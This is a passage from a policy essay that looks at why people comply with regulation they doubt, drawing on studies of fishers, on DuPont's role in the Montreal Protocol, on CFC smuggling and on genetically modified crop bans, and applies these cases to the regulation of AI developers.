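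Trust in the scientists may matter more where inspectors are scarce. In 2016, researchers interviewed 41 professional fishers in one community in the Pantanal, a vast wetland in Brazil, and asked how often they expected to break the minimum size rule for a fish called the pacu. Only six said never. Fishers who had more trust in the scientists who help set the rules expected to break the rule less often, and this trust was the best predictor of their answers (rank correlation −0.717). Their views of their chances of being caught did not predict their answers. The correlation is high, but it comes from one small community, and a scientist asked the questions, so fishers eager to please might well have exaggerated both their trust and their obedience.

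The Scottish Government's *Fishers' Behaviour and Attitudes Towards Compliance and Enforcement* reports a small survey, in which five people made up 13% of respondents. Only 26% of the fishers thought the regulations were fair, but 62% thought compliance was the right thing to do. At least a third therefore thought it right to obey rules they didn't call fair. 79% said they complied to avoid enforcement action, so many must have had both reasons. In interviews, fishers objected to "flawed" science, laxer treatment of foreign boats, and a lack of consultation. Virologists have also complained about a lack of consultation on rules for their research.

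### Willing, grudging and creative compliance

Two skippers can obey the same catch rule and regard it quite differently. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Bending rules or grudgingly accepting them* describes interviews with 35 Swedish fishers in the Baltic. Wijnand Boonstra and two colleagues paid special attention to jokes and complaints, and sorted the fishers' attitudes into commitment, reluctance, creativity and resistance.

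A committed fisher complies willingly. A reluctant one often accepts a rule's aim but dislikes how the authorities make and enforce it. He complies grudgingly and keeps officials at a distance. Creative fishers look for ways around the rule. Some registered their boats in countries with laxer laws, and some cut the stern off a boat to meet a size limit. The researchers also count illegal dumping of unwanted fish as creative compliance, though it is better described as a hidden breach.

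Fisheries inspectors can't easily tell willing compliance from grudging compliance, because the catch is legal either way. The difference appears when conditions change. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, fisheries that looked stable and law-abiding have quickly stopped complying, surprising managers who had ignored fishers' grievances. Likewise, an AI developer that files every required safety report may be committed to the rule or waiting for a chance to escape it.

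Grudging compliance can still be quite durable. For *Do Norms Count?* (2002), Gezelius spent part of 1997 in a Norwegian fishing village, given the pseudonym Uerhavn, and talked to about 25 people there. The authorities had closed the fishery for saithe, a relative of cod, to many of the local boats. Fishers could not catch much else without also catching illegal amounts of saithe. A fish buyer within reach was sometimes willing to falsify the paperwork, and the fishers thought the authorities were unlikely to find out. Most of them stayed ashore anyway, even though they also distrusted the scientists and agreed that rules for small boats were unnecessary.

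Although the villagers thought the rule pointless, the fishers obeyed it, mainly because it was the law. They also feared village gossip, and they thought it wrong to gain an advantage over colleagues who were keeping to the same rules. One fisher turned down a buyer who offered to take undersized fish while other boats had gone north to fish legally, because "you just don't do" that to your comrades.

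Some official enforcement was still necessary. The village ignored breaches of certain local regulations that the authorities had never enforced. Gezelius thinks that even modest enforcement confirmed that a law was genuine. L and qF are therefore less separate than the compliance condition suggests, since a rule nobody enforces may lose its moral weight as well as its deterrent effect.

It also isn't clear how much of this carries over to AI companies. Everyone in Uerhavn knew everyone else, and a fisher who lost his neighbours' respect had nowhere else to go. Executives and engineers at rival AI companies may know each other too, but a company can keep its training runs secret from its rivals.

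#### Lying to a regulator one dislikes

Rules that depend on self-reporting need honesty as well as obedience. When the European Union banned fishers from throwing unwanted catch back into the sea, it did not increase monitoring, so it had to rely on fishers' own reports. Drupp, Khadjavi and Quaas (2019), in *Truth-telling and the regulator*, tested whether dislike of the EU makes German fishers less honest. The fishers rated their trust in the EU at 2.39 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9.

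The researchers had a letter sent to all 896 registered commercial fishers, asking them to toss a coin four times and report the number of tails. Each reported tail earned €5, and nobody could check the tosses. Honest fishers would report two tails on average. Some letters carried only the logos of the research institutions, some added the EU flag, and some added the flag and a statement that the EU had funded the research.

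| Letter | Fishers | Average tails reported | Reported four tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No EU flag | 42 | 2.38 | 5% |
| EU flag | 36 | 2.64 | 17% |
| EU flag and funding statement | 42 | 2.38 | 12% |

Fishers who saw the flag alone claimed more on average than those whose letter had no flag, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). It was statistically significant at the 10% level only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and pay. The letter that also mentioned EU funding produced the same average as the letter without the flag. The researchers had expected it to produce the most lying, because it suggested there was plenty of EU money to take. They found some support for the flag's effect in a similar experiment with 1,200 British people who had voted to leave the EU.

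The evidence that a disliked regulator gets less honest reports is therefore suggestive at best. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people who distrust a regulator don't lie as much as they can. Only about one fisher in nine claimed the full €20, and fishers who got the letter without the flag exaggerated less than students who did the same task.

### When people think the outcome is wrong

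The strongest evidence against relying on fair process comes from the social psychologist Linda Skitka, who distinguishes moral convictions (beliefs that something is right or wrong in itself) from ordinary preferences. She and Elizabeth Mullen studied opinions about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose Miami relatives wanted to keep him in the United States while his father wanted him back. They surveyed a national sample of Americans before federal agents seized the boy in April 2000, after the raid, and again after he returned to Cuba.

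People with strong moral convictions about the case accepted the outcome mainly when it matched those convictions. Their earlier opinions of the process did little to predict whether they would accept it. They also thought the process fairer when it had produced the result they believed was right. If Skitka is right, a regulator can't win over such people by improving its hearings, because they will judge the hearings unfair if the decision goes against their convictions.

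Uerhavn's fishers had a similar limit. They believed that a fisher's right to earn a reasonable living could outweigh the duty to obey. Those who had already had a good season were expected to stay in harbour during the closure, and did. A few of those in real difficulty went on fishing and falsified their papers, and the others mostly let them. Gezelius notes that a fisher could break the law at little social risk to make ends meet, but not to get rich. Fishers who planned to fish illegally often talked about it openly beforehand to make sure the village would accept their case.

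Whether fair procedure can win over people who doubt AI risk therefore depends on why they object. A developer that considers a testing duty a waste of money has a preference, and a fair hearing may be enough. Someone who thinks that slowing AI will cost lives by delaying medicines, or that the state has no right to act on beliefs they reject, may have a moral conviction that a fair hearing won't overcome. A company that expects a rule to ruin it can make the same excuse as the struggling fishers, and its rivals may sympathise. Fair procedure probably works best for rules that cost little to follow, but regulators also need it least for those rules.

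### Why contesting the science can pay

Fair treatment also competes with financial interests. *Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* models the dispute over cod on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. Government scientists drag nets at randomly chosen spots and find few cod. Fishers say that they find plenty and that the scientists are looking in the wrong places.

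Fishers and scientists both describe honestly what they see, but the scientists have a better picture of the cod stock. Fishing boats go where cod gather, and the rules require nets that let small fish escape and keep boats away from spawning cod, so the rules are part of the reason fishers get a misleading picture. The share of scientists' tows that caught no cod rose from 42% in the 1970s to 65% in the 2010s, and the average catch in the successful tows also fell, which is hard to explain if the cod had merely bunched together.

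In the model, fishers' belief about the stock is a weighted average:

ρ × (what their own catches suggest) + (1 − ρ) × (what the official scientists say)

where ρ is their confidence in their own view. They pay for lobbyists and consultants to challenge the science if the extra profit they expect from a higher catch limit, discounted for the wait, exceeds the cost.

The researchers reran the official 2012 assessment as if the empty survey nets had caught fish in proportion to nearby commercial catches. This roughly doubled the estimate of spawning cod in 2011, from 22,058 to 47,310 tonnes. They then projected the vessel owners' earnings over three years, about as long as each assessment governs the limits. At a discount rate of 2%, the official limits would earn the owners $116 million. Higher limits based on the fishers' view would earn them $201 million if the fishers were right about the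 stock, and $196 million if they were wrong.

Fishers who are completely sure of themselves therefore expect to gain $85 million from the higher limits. With only 10% confidence they expect

0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 80 = $80.5 million

Belief hardly matters, because the stock takes years to collapse. If the fishers are wrong, the stock starts shrinking by 2021 and is effectively gone by 2025. Through 2030, the industry would lose up to $520 million compared with keeping to the official limits, depending on the discount rate.

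*Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* attributes the conflict to honest but biased beliefs. Its three-year figures support short horizons as an explanation at least as strongly, since even fishers who fully accepted the official science would gain $80 million by getting the limits raised. Explaining the science to them better would not remove that incentive. The model also shows expected gains over the longer period when initial confidence is very low, but this result depends on its assumptions about how fishers learn. A good season can restore their faith in their own view, and they become certain they were wrong only in 2027, when the stock is usually gone.

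A developer that expects to raise money or release its next model within a year is in a similar position. It could gain from disputing a safety assessment it half believes, and a fair hearing would give it another place to do so.

### Sharing the data and the decisions

Many people who study fisheries recommend involving fishers in the research. Massachusetts, for example, surveys Gulf of Maine cod with the fishing industry. *Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* argues that such projects can build trust if fishers take part at every step, from design to execution. It also suggests rotating the closed areas so that fishers see more of the stock, and recommends courses for them on how assessments work. These ideas are sensible, but the paper's model does not test whether they change anyone's mind.

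Co-management goes further and gives fishers a share in making or running the rules. Ellegård reports on a survey in which Swedish commercial fishers mostly favoured regional co-management. They also said that 90% of Swedish catches were reported despite limited controls, though fishers are not neutral on that point. Owners of large and small vessels disagreed significantly about co-management and other questions, so a regulator that consults "the industry" may be hearing from only one part of it.

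The results in practice look mixed. In Britain, producers' organisations made up of fishers set the catch restrictions for their members. Hatcher and colleagues interviewed 57 skippers who belonged to one and 12 who did not. Fifty of the skippers admitted exceeding their quotas, so at least 38 of them were members. They had hidden the extra fish from their own organisation as well as from the government.

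The Pantanal also has co-management on paper. Fishers' associations sit on the council that sets the rules, along with scientists, officials and legislators. But fishers had to travel about 50 kilometres to association meetings and about 150 to council meetings, and almost none of those interviewed thought they had enough say. A right to take part is unlikely to make a rule legitimate if few people can use it.

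Norway has consulted its fishing industry for years through an annual meeting on quotas and regulations. *'It builds on trust'* (2025) surveyed 184 owners of Norwegian boats that fish for cod or herring. Their average trust in fisheries management was only slightly above neutral. Trust was higher among owners who thought that the data was good and that the managers meant well and had values similar to their own.

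That trust did not extend to a newer dispute. Norway allows boats to catch *Calanus*, a tiny crustacean near the bottom of the food web, and many cod and herring fishers fear that this will harm the fish they depend on. The owners' average trust in the management of this fishery was between "not at all" and "not very much". Their trust in fisheries management as a whole did not predict their trust in this case, and their views of the data and the managers did not consistently predict it either. If AI resembles *Calanus*, a government can't count on trust earned in ordinary regulation when it turns to a new and disputed hazard.

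#### Consultation and capture

Giving doubters a say also gives them a chance to weaken the rule. In the United States, the fishing industry can hire consultants to serve on a panel that supplies information for stock assessments, and it can press the regional councils to shrink the safety margins in the quotas. If the council on Georges Bank had accepted the fishers' view in 2012, the cod would have disappeared, according to the model, even though everyone at the meeting might have felt fairly treated.

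People notice when their evidence never counts, so a regulator can't avoid this problem by listening politely and changing nothing. It could instead let doubters influence how scientists measure the hazard, but not set the limits. Fishers might choose some of the survey sites and watch the nets come up, while officials with no stake in the catch set the quota. European and American officials who consult developers about AI rules could likewise let sceptical companies help design the tests, but not decide the limits.

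Even this has a weakness, since the fishers' whole case on Georges Bank depends on how scientists should count empty nets, and a small change in method doubled the estimate of the stock. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the method before the first tow, just as the parties to a conditional rule have to agree on the test before anyone knows the result.

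## Ozone: whether evidence or profit won over the producers

The fishers of Georges Bank stood to gain by disputing the science behind their quotas. DuPont, the American chemical company, was in a similar position in the 1970s, when scientists first suggested that one of its best-known products would destroy the ozone layer. It resisted most limits on the product for more than a decade, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making the product. Every state in the world now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the product.

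Scholars disagree about why DuPont changed its position. If evidence persuaded the company, more research might also persuade developers who doubt AI risk. If it changed its position because the rule had become profitable, regulators should look for rules that some developers can profit from.

### From theory to aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. Maxwell and Briscoe write in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

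In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Lovelock thought them harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, worked out what would become of them and published their theory in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

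Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat both steps, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. But in 1974 this was only a prediction, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

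*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes a trade magazine from July 1975 in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". The quotation comes second-hand from an opponent. It also fits poorly with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of Irving Shapiro, who became chairman in 1974 and thought that openly fighting environmental laws did the industry no good. DuPont had also made a promise in a *New York Times* advertisement that June: if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". It didn't say what evidence would count or who would judge it.

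DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Consumers acted before the government did. In 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Others followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, according to the Clinton White House, and two years later the United States banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols.

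The ban left American producers with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. European governments rejected the American approach, so companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market.

DuPont had meanwhile been looking for substitutes for CFCs, and spent about $70 million on this research in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). The company identified HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

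In 1980, after an Academy report predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its controls beyond aerosols. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the extension. The hazard then seemed to shrink, as the Academy lowered the predicted loss to between 2% and 4% in 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration was also unsympathetic to new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

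### The ozone hole and DuPont's reversal

In May 1985 British scientists reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had expected a gradual decline, and they argued about whether chlorine or a natural process had caused the loss. The ozone hole was a trigger event, meaning a visible discovery or accident that changes the politics of a contested hazard. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

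In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence for the company. They had good figures on CFC production because DuPont had helped the industry set up a reporting system. The figures showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the aerosol market, and the industry expected this growth to continue. When Steed and McFarland put the expected growth into the models, almost every scenario produced a significant loss of ozone. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

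DuPont announced its new position that September, after the Alliance had announced its own. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and added that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. But in the 1970s it had expected research to provide a quick answer, and it now said that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades. Nobody could name a safe rate of growth, and all the models predicted serious depletion if emissions rose to three to five times their current level. DuPont therefore thought it "prudent to limit" emissions worldwide. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if companies had the necessary incentives.

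DuPont was arguing here for a precautionary rule, though it saw no present danger. It had earlier defended waiting by saying that evidence would arrive before the harm did, but it no longer believed that. In terms of the earlier condition for restricting now, DuPont had raised its estimate of s, the chance that a real hazard causes harm before there is a convincing warning, more clearly than its estimate of r, the probability that the hazard is real.

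Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It called for halving CFC production and imports from their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that the real cut was only about 35%, because industrialised countries could produce extra for export to developing countries. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, but it preferred the treaty to the stricter domestic rules it otherwise expected.

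The evidence improved almost at once. Aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, which linked the hole to chlorine. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs, three weeks after the refusal according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

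### Doubters in Reagan's cabinet

Many of President Reagan's officials still doubted the hazard after DuPont had accepted a limit. Donald Hodel, the Interior secretary, led the sceptics in the cabinet. In a February 1987 memo, Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-out, and observed that it could end up allied with Germany's Green Party. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes the memo. In March, Commerce Department officials asked for assurance that the EPA hadn't decided the results of its studies in advance, and called the proposed substitute 134a a "mysterious substance". Their questions are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V* folder.

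In June, the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet body responsible, told Reagan that its members disagreed about how reliable the science was. They all still supported a freeze at 1986 levels, but differed on how later cuts should take effect.

| How the cut would take effect | First cut, of 20% | Second cut, of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically, unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it | EPA, State, Justice, Health, Energy, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality; Commerce and Defense for all but one chemical | EPA, State |
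| Only if a majority voted for it after a scientific review | Interior | Justice, Health, Energy, Defense, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality |
| No cut scheduled for now | Office of Science and Technology Policy | Commerce, Interior, Office of Science and Technology Policy |

All three options left room for new evidence, but if the evidence stayed unclear, the cut would go ahead under the first option and not under the other two. Officials were in effect voting on the burden of proof, which is easier to settle as a voting rule than as a principle. Unlike the automatic cuts, most of the AI commitments described earlier impose nothing until a test finds a danger.

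White House economists helped to win over some of the doubters. The Council of Economic Advisers was at first sceptical of regulation, but in May 1987 it estimated that the freeze and first cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. The figures relied on EPA projections as far ahead as 2165, which the sceptics distrusted. But if the benefits are 100 times the costs when the projections are right, and zero when they are wrong, the rule is worth having for anyone who gives the projections more than a 1% chance of being right. Sunstein later used similar figures to explain why the United States accepted Montreal and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty. The second cut would save another 78,700 lives, less than a tenth as many as the freeze and first cut, and the agencies disagreed more about it.

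Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had chosen the EPA and State Department's option on every disputed point. The National Security Archive calls the change "something of a mystery" but credits pressure from Secretary of State George Shultz and, probably, the economists' study. It also notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives.

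The sceptics also had a reason to want a treaty even if they thought the hazard was imaginary. The Domestic Policy Council warned that without one, Congress and the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone, which would hurt American companies and do little for the ozone layer. The EPA was already under a court timetable for deciding on further regulation, according to draft testimony in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* folder.

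### The scientists' influence and the producers' profits

Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits an epistemic community, the kind of expert network described earlier. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on official files. In his account, atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded individuals and also gained control of some channels of government decision-making. They most influenced the United States and DuPont, whose policy changes altered the situation for everyone else.

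UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* explains that Haas includes Molina and Rowland in the epistemic community. He also includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. The claim about the American government is therefore partly true by definition, because Benedick belonged to both the epistemic community and the government. DuPont is a better test, because its managers had a product to protect.

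Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's conduct to its commercial interests. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Buyers could tolerate the increase because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But no customer would switch while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

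An example with invented figures shows why a worldwide rule mattered. A company sells 200 million pounds of CFCs a year at a profit of 5 cents a pound, and earns $10 million. A substitute would make a profit of 60 cents a pound, but customers would buy only half as much. If every producer has to stop making CFCs, the company earns $60 million a year from the substitute. If only this company stops, its customers buy CFCs from its rivals and it earns nothing. C in the compliance condition is therefore negative for the worldwide rule, and the company would support the rule even if it put p at zero.

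DuPont gave officials somewhat lower prices for the substitutes than Maxwell and Briscoe do. In early 1987 its representative told an EPA panel that HFC-134a would cost $2 to $4 a pound, against about 70 cents for the CFC it would replace, or three to six times as much. The likely substitute for another common CFC would cost two to four times as much as that CFC. The panel expected several companies to compete to make these chemicals, which would limit profits. But like Maxwell and Briscoe, it thought the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, rather than technical problems, was holding the substitutes back.

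DuPont didn't get everything it expected either. Congress taxed away some of the extra profit from scarce CFCs. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's substitute. One manager explained, "The writing was on the wall." These disappointments came later, so they don't count against the claim that the hope of profit influenced DuPont in 1986.

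#### What the dates suggest

DuPont dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, after predicted ozone depletion and the threat of regulation had fallen at the same time, so either evidence or profit could explain the decision.

Neither evidence nor profit fully explains DuPont's change in 1986. DuPont acted while it still called the uncertainties large, and before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. But profit alone doesn't explain the timing, because CFC margins had been thin for years and DuPont had known about HFC-134a for a decade. By 1986, however, CFC sales were growing again and the ozone hole had made American regulation much more likely. The evidence therefore seems to have influenced DuPont partly through its own scientists and partly by alarming people who could regulate it.

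DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is better evidence for Haas. Prices and margins can't have changed much in three weeks, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel had reported that ozone had already been lost. McFarland was the panel's only industry member, which must have made its findings harder for DuPont to dismiss. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

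Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already committed itself to substitutes in 1986 and was only speeding up. Its managers knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter regulation, and one vice-president argued that a competitor would announce a phase-out first if DuPont did not. Bedsole's testimony is also weaker than it sounds, since managers who already expected to profit from substitutes had less need to discuss the money. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of the Freon division, which made CFCs, as saying in 1988, "There is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there." The new evidence probably prompted DuPont to act that month, but it could afford to do so because of the substitutes.

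#### The European producers

European companies had access to the same research, and British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Yet ICI and Atochem did not follow DuPont in 1986. The European industry reluctantly accepted a limit on production, but only one that allowed some growth, and Falkner writes that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The European companies suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They still had aerosol sales to lose and faced no comparable threat of regulation at home.

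Their governments were divided too. A *New York Times* report in the Reagan Library's files, from talks in Vienna in February 1987, puts West Germany close to the American position and Britain at the other extreme. Benedick accused some participants of caring more about short-term profits than about future generations. A defender of Haas could answer that the scientists had more influence in Washington than in London. That is plausible, but it would mean that the same evidence had different effects depending on who held office and what local companies sold.

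The comparison also weakens Maxwell and Briscoe's argument. They say that DuPont and the European producers had the same long-term economic interests, so those interests can't explain why the companies behaved differently. The difference most likely came from the aerosol market and the threat of American regulation.

Falkner's account of the years after Montreal supports the commercial explanation more strongly. ICI concentrated on HFCs, which contain no chlorine. DuPont and Atochem developed HFCs too, but also expanded production of HCFCs, which destroy ozone, though less than CFCs do. By the early 1990s most European governments were pressing for an early end to some of these transitional chemicals. France, Atochem's home, was the exception, and the United States was now less strict than most of Europe. Governments on both sides could read the same scientific assessments, but they took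 positions that suited their companies' products.

DuPont followed a similar pattern. In 1990 it urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace HCFCs. In 1991, after scientists found that ozone depletion was advancing faster than expected, it brought forward the end of its CFC production to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It had become quicker to act on evidence against CFCs, which it was abandoning, than on evidence against the HCFCs it hoped to sell.

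Falkner also offers his own explanation, which he calls technological power. Governments never seriously considered seeking substitutes themselves, so they depended on the companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise think the case for a phase-out became much stronger once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. AI developers have a similar advantage in judging which safeguards are feasible. But it is hard to name a product that a frontier developer could sell only if governments banned its current one. Nvidia's software for restraining agents may come closest, but Nvidia can sell it without a ban.

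#### Evidence that could decide

DuPont's internal papers from 1985 and 1986 would be the most useful evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe would have the better case if managers already had forecasts that a cap would be profitable when they commissioned the scientific review, and Haas would have the better case if managers accepted the cap expecting to lose money. Records from March 1988 could show whether the company was ready to phase out CFCs before it saw the panel's results. Maxwell and Briscoe spoke to DuPont officials, but people asked years later why they made a popular decision may remember the reasons that reflect well on them.

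It would also help to study chemicals for which the evidence and the producers' profits favoured different outcomes. Methyl bromide, a fumigant that depletes ozone, comes fairly close. American producers and farmers fought a ban on it for economic reasons, which favours the commercial explanation. But experts also disagreed about whether alternatives were feasible, so the producers faced both less united scientific advice and a less attractive market.

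On present evidence, profit seems to explain more of the difference between companies, and science more of the timing. The two also depended on each other. Governments would probably not have created a market for substitutes without the ozone hole, and DuPont would have had much more reason to keep disputing the science if there had been no substitutes.

### What brought in the developing countries

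Developing countries had a stronger objection than DuPont. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs and now wanted poorer countries to give up cheap refrigeration. India did not attend the Montreal conference, and China did not sign there. Developing countries' CFC consumption was growing fast enough to threaten the treaty if they stayed out. NJIT notes that in March 1989 these countries opposed a faster timetable, citing the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty.

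The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. This suited doubters, who could put off most of the cost while scientists learned more. Reagan's advisers had unanimously supported a grace period, although a draft paper for them warned that the concessions under discussion could double the global production ceiling if countries used them fully.

In London in June 1990, industrialised countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the move away from CFCs. The parties also agreed to end CFC production entirely, by 2000 in the industrialised countries. Developing countries had complained about both cost and uncertainty fifteen months earlier, and the fund dealt only with cost. Their agreement therefore suggests that cost had been the larger obstacle, though the evidence had also become stronger. Developing countries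 also wanted the industrialised countries to make their companies license the new technology, but the industrialised countries refused.

Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The Domestic Policy Council wanted to make sure countries could not profit by staying out. Governments agreed most readily to stop importing CFCs in bulk from outsiders. Restricting products was harder, and Commerce Department officials thought that finding components with CFCs from non-members inside products assembled elsewhere "borders on the impossible". The trade limits and the fund arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which brought in more countries.

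The treaty's non-compliance procedure is based on the assumption that many countries breach the treaty because they are unable to comply. A country that expects to miss a target can report itself to a ten-member committee, which works out a plan with it. The parties may respond by assisting the country, formally cautioning it or suspending some of its rights under the treaty. A government that expects help has more reason to admit a problem than one that expects a fine. The procedure is less useful against a government that doubts the hazard and conceals what its factories do.

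The treaty's overall record is good. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over. They extended the treaty in 2016 to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets.

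### Smuggling and secret production

The different phase-out schedules helped create a black market. In the 1990s the United States taxed CFCs and then stopped most production, while factories in some other countries could still make them legally. Many American cars and refrigerators still needed the old refrigerant, so smugglers bought it abroad and sold it in the United States, sometimes labelled as recycled. The difference in price was enough to attract them, so their opinion of the ozone science hardly mattered.

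The most serious known breach came after the worldwide ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used in insulating foam, had been rising for about five years. NOAA described the finding in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of the gas, and researchers used weather models to trace the air to China. In 2019 they attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40% to 60% of the global increase, to eastern China. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that the results "strongly suggest a violation of the Montreal Protocol". There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the source of the rest.

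The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. By 2019 global emissions had returned to their average for 2008 to 2012, and Science News reports that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) concludes that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But it estimates that eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and much of this could still escape.

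The scale of the cheating is less certain than its existence. Liu, Duan and colleagues argued in 2025 that changes in leaks from old stocks could have raised emissions between 2014 and 2018, so earlier studies may have overestimated secret production. Leaks are unlikely to explain all of the rise, though, because emissions fell after inspections, which would not have stopped old foam from leaking.

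Scientists took about five years to expose a breach that had released thousands of tonnes of gas. The treaty's monitoring still has gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. In November 2026 the parties only encouraged one another to share measurements, and they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

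## Genetically modified crops: bans that farmers and trading partners thought baseless

A farmer who wants to grow a banned genetically modified (GM) crop may need only a few sacks of seed, because part of one harvest can be planted as seed for the next, whereas CFC smugglers needed a steady supply of gas from foreign factories. Breeders make GM crops by inserting genes into a plant, usually from another species, using the recombinant DNA methods that biologists debated at Asilomar. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes them produce a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars.

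Brazil and India prohibited GM crops that had not passed their safety procedures, and farmers in both countries planted them anyway on a huge scale. The European Union (EU) and Mexico also restricted GM crops, and countries that wanted to export to them called the restrictions unscientific.

### What scientists concluded about safety

Most of the evidence on whether approved GM foods are safe to eat supports the people who rejected the bans. ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) quotes second-hand the World Health Organization's view that GM foods on the market "have passed safety assessments" and are unlikely to harm health. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that approved GM crops are riskier to eat than conventional ones. The EU's food safety agency often reaches similar conclusions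 about individual crops. In July 2025, for example, it gave a favourable opinion on a GM cotton, according to a European Parliament document.

Regulators examined GM crops one at a time, so these findings don't show that putting any gene into any plant would be safe. Nobody had tested some of the seed that farmers bought illegally. Much of the evidence also came after the bans. When a Brazilian court stopped GM soya in 1998, American farmers had been growing it for only about two years.

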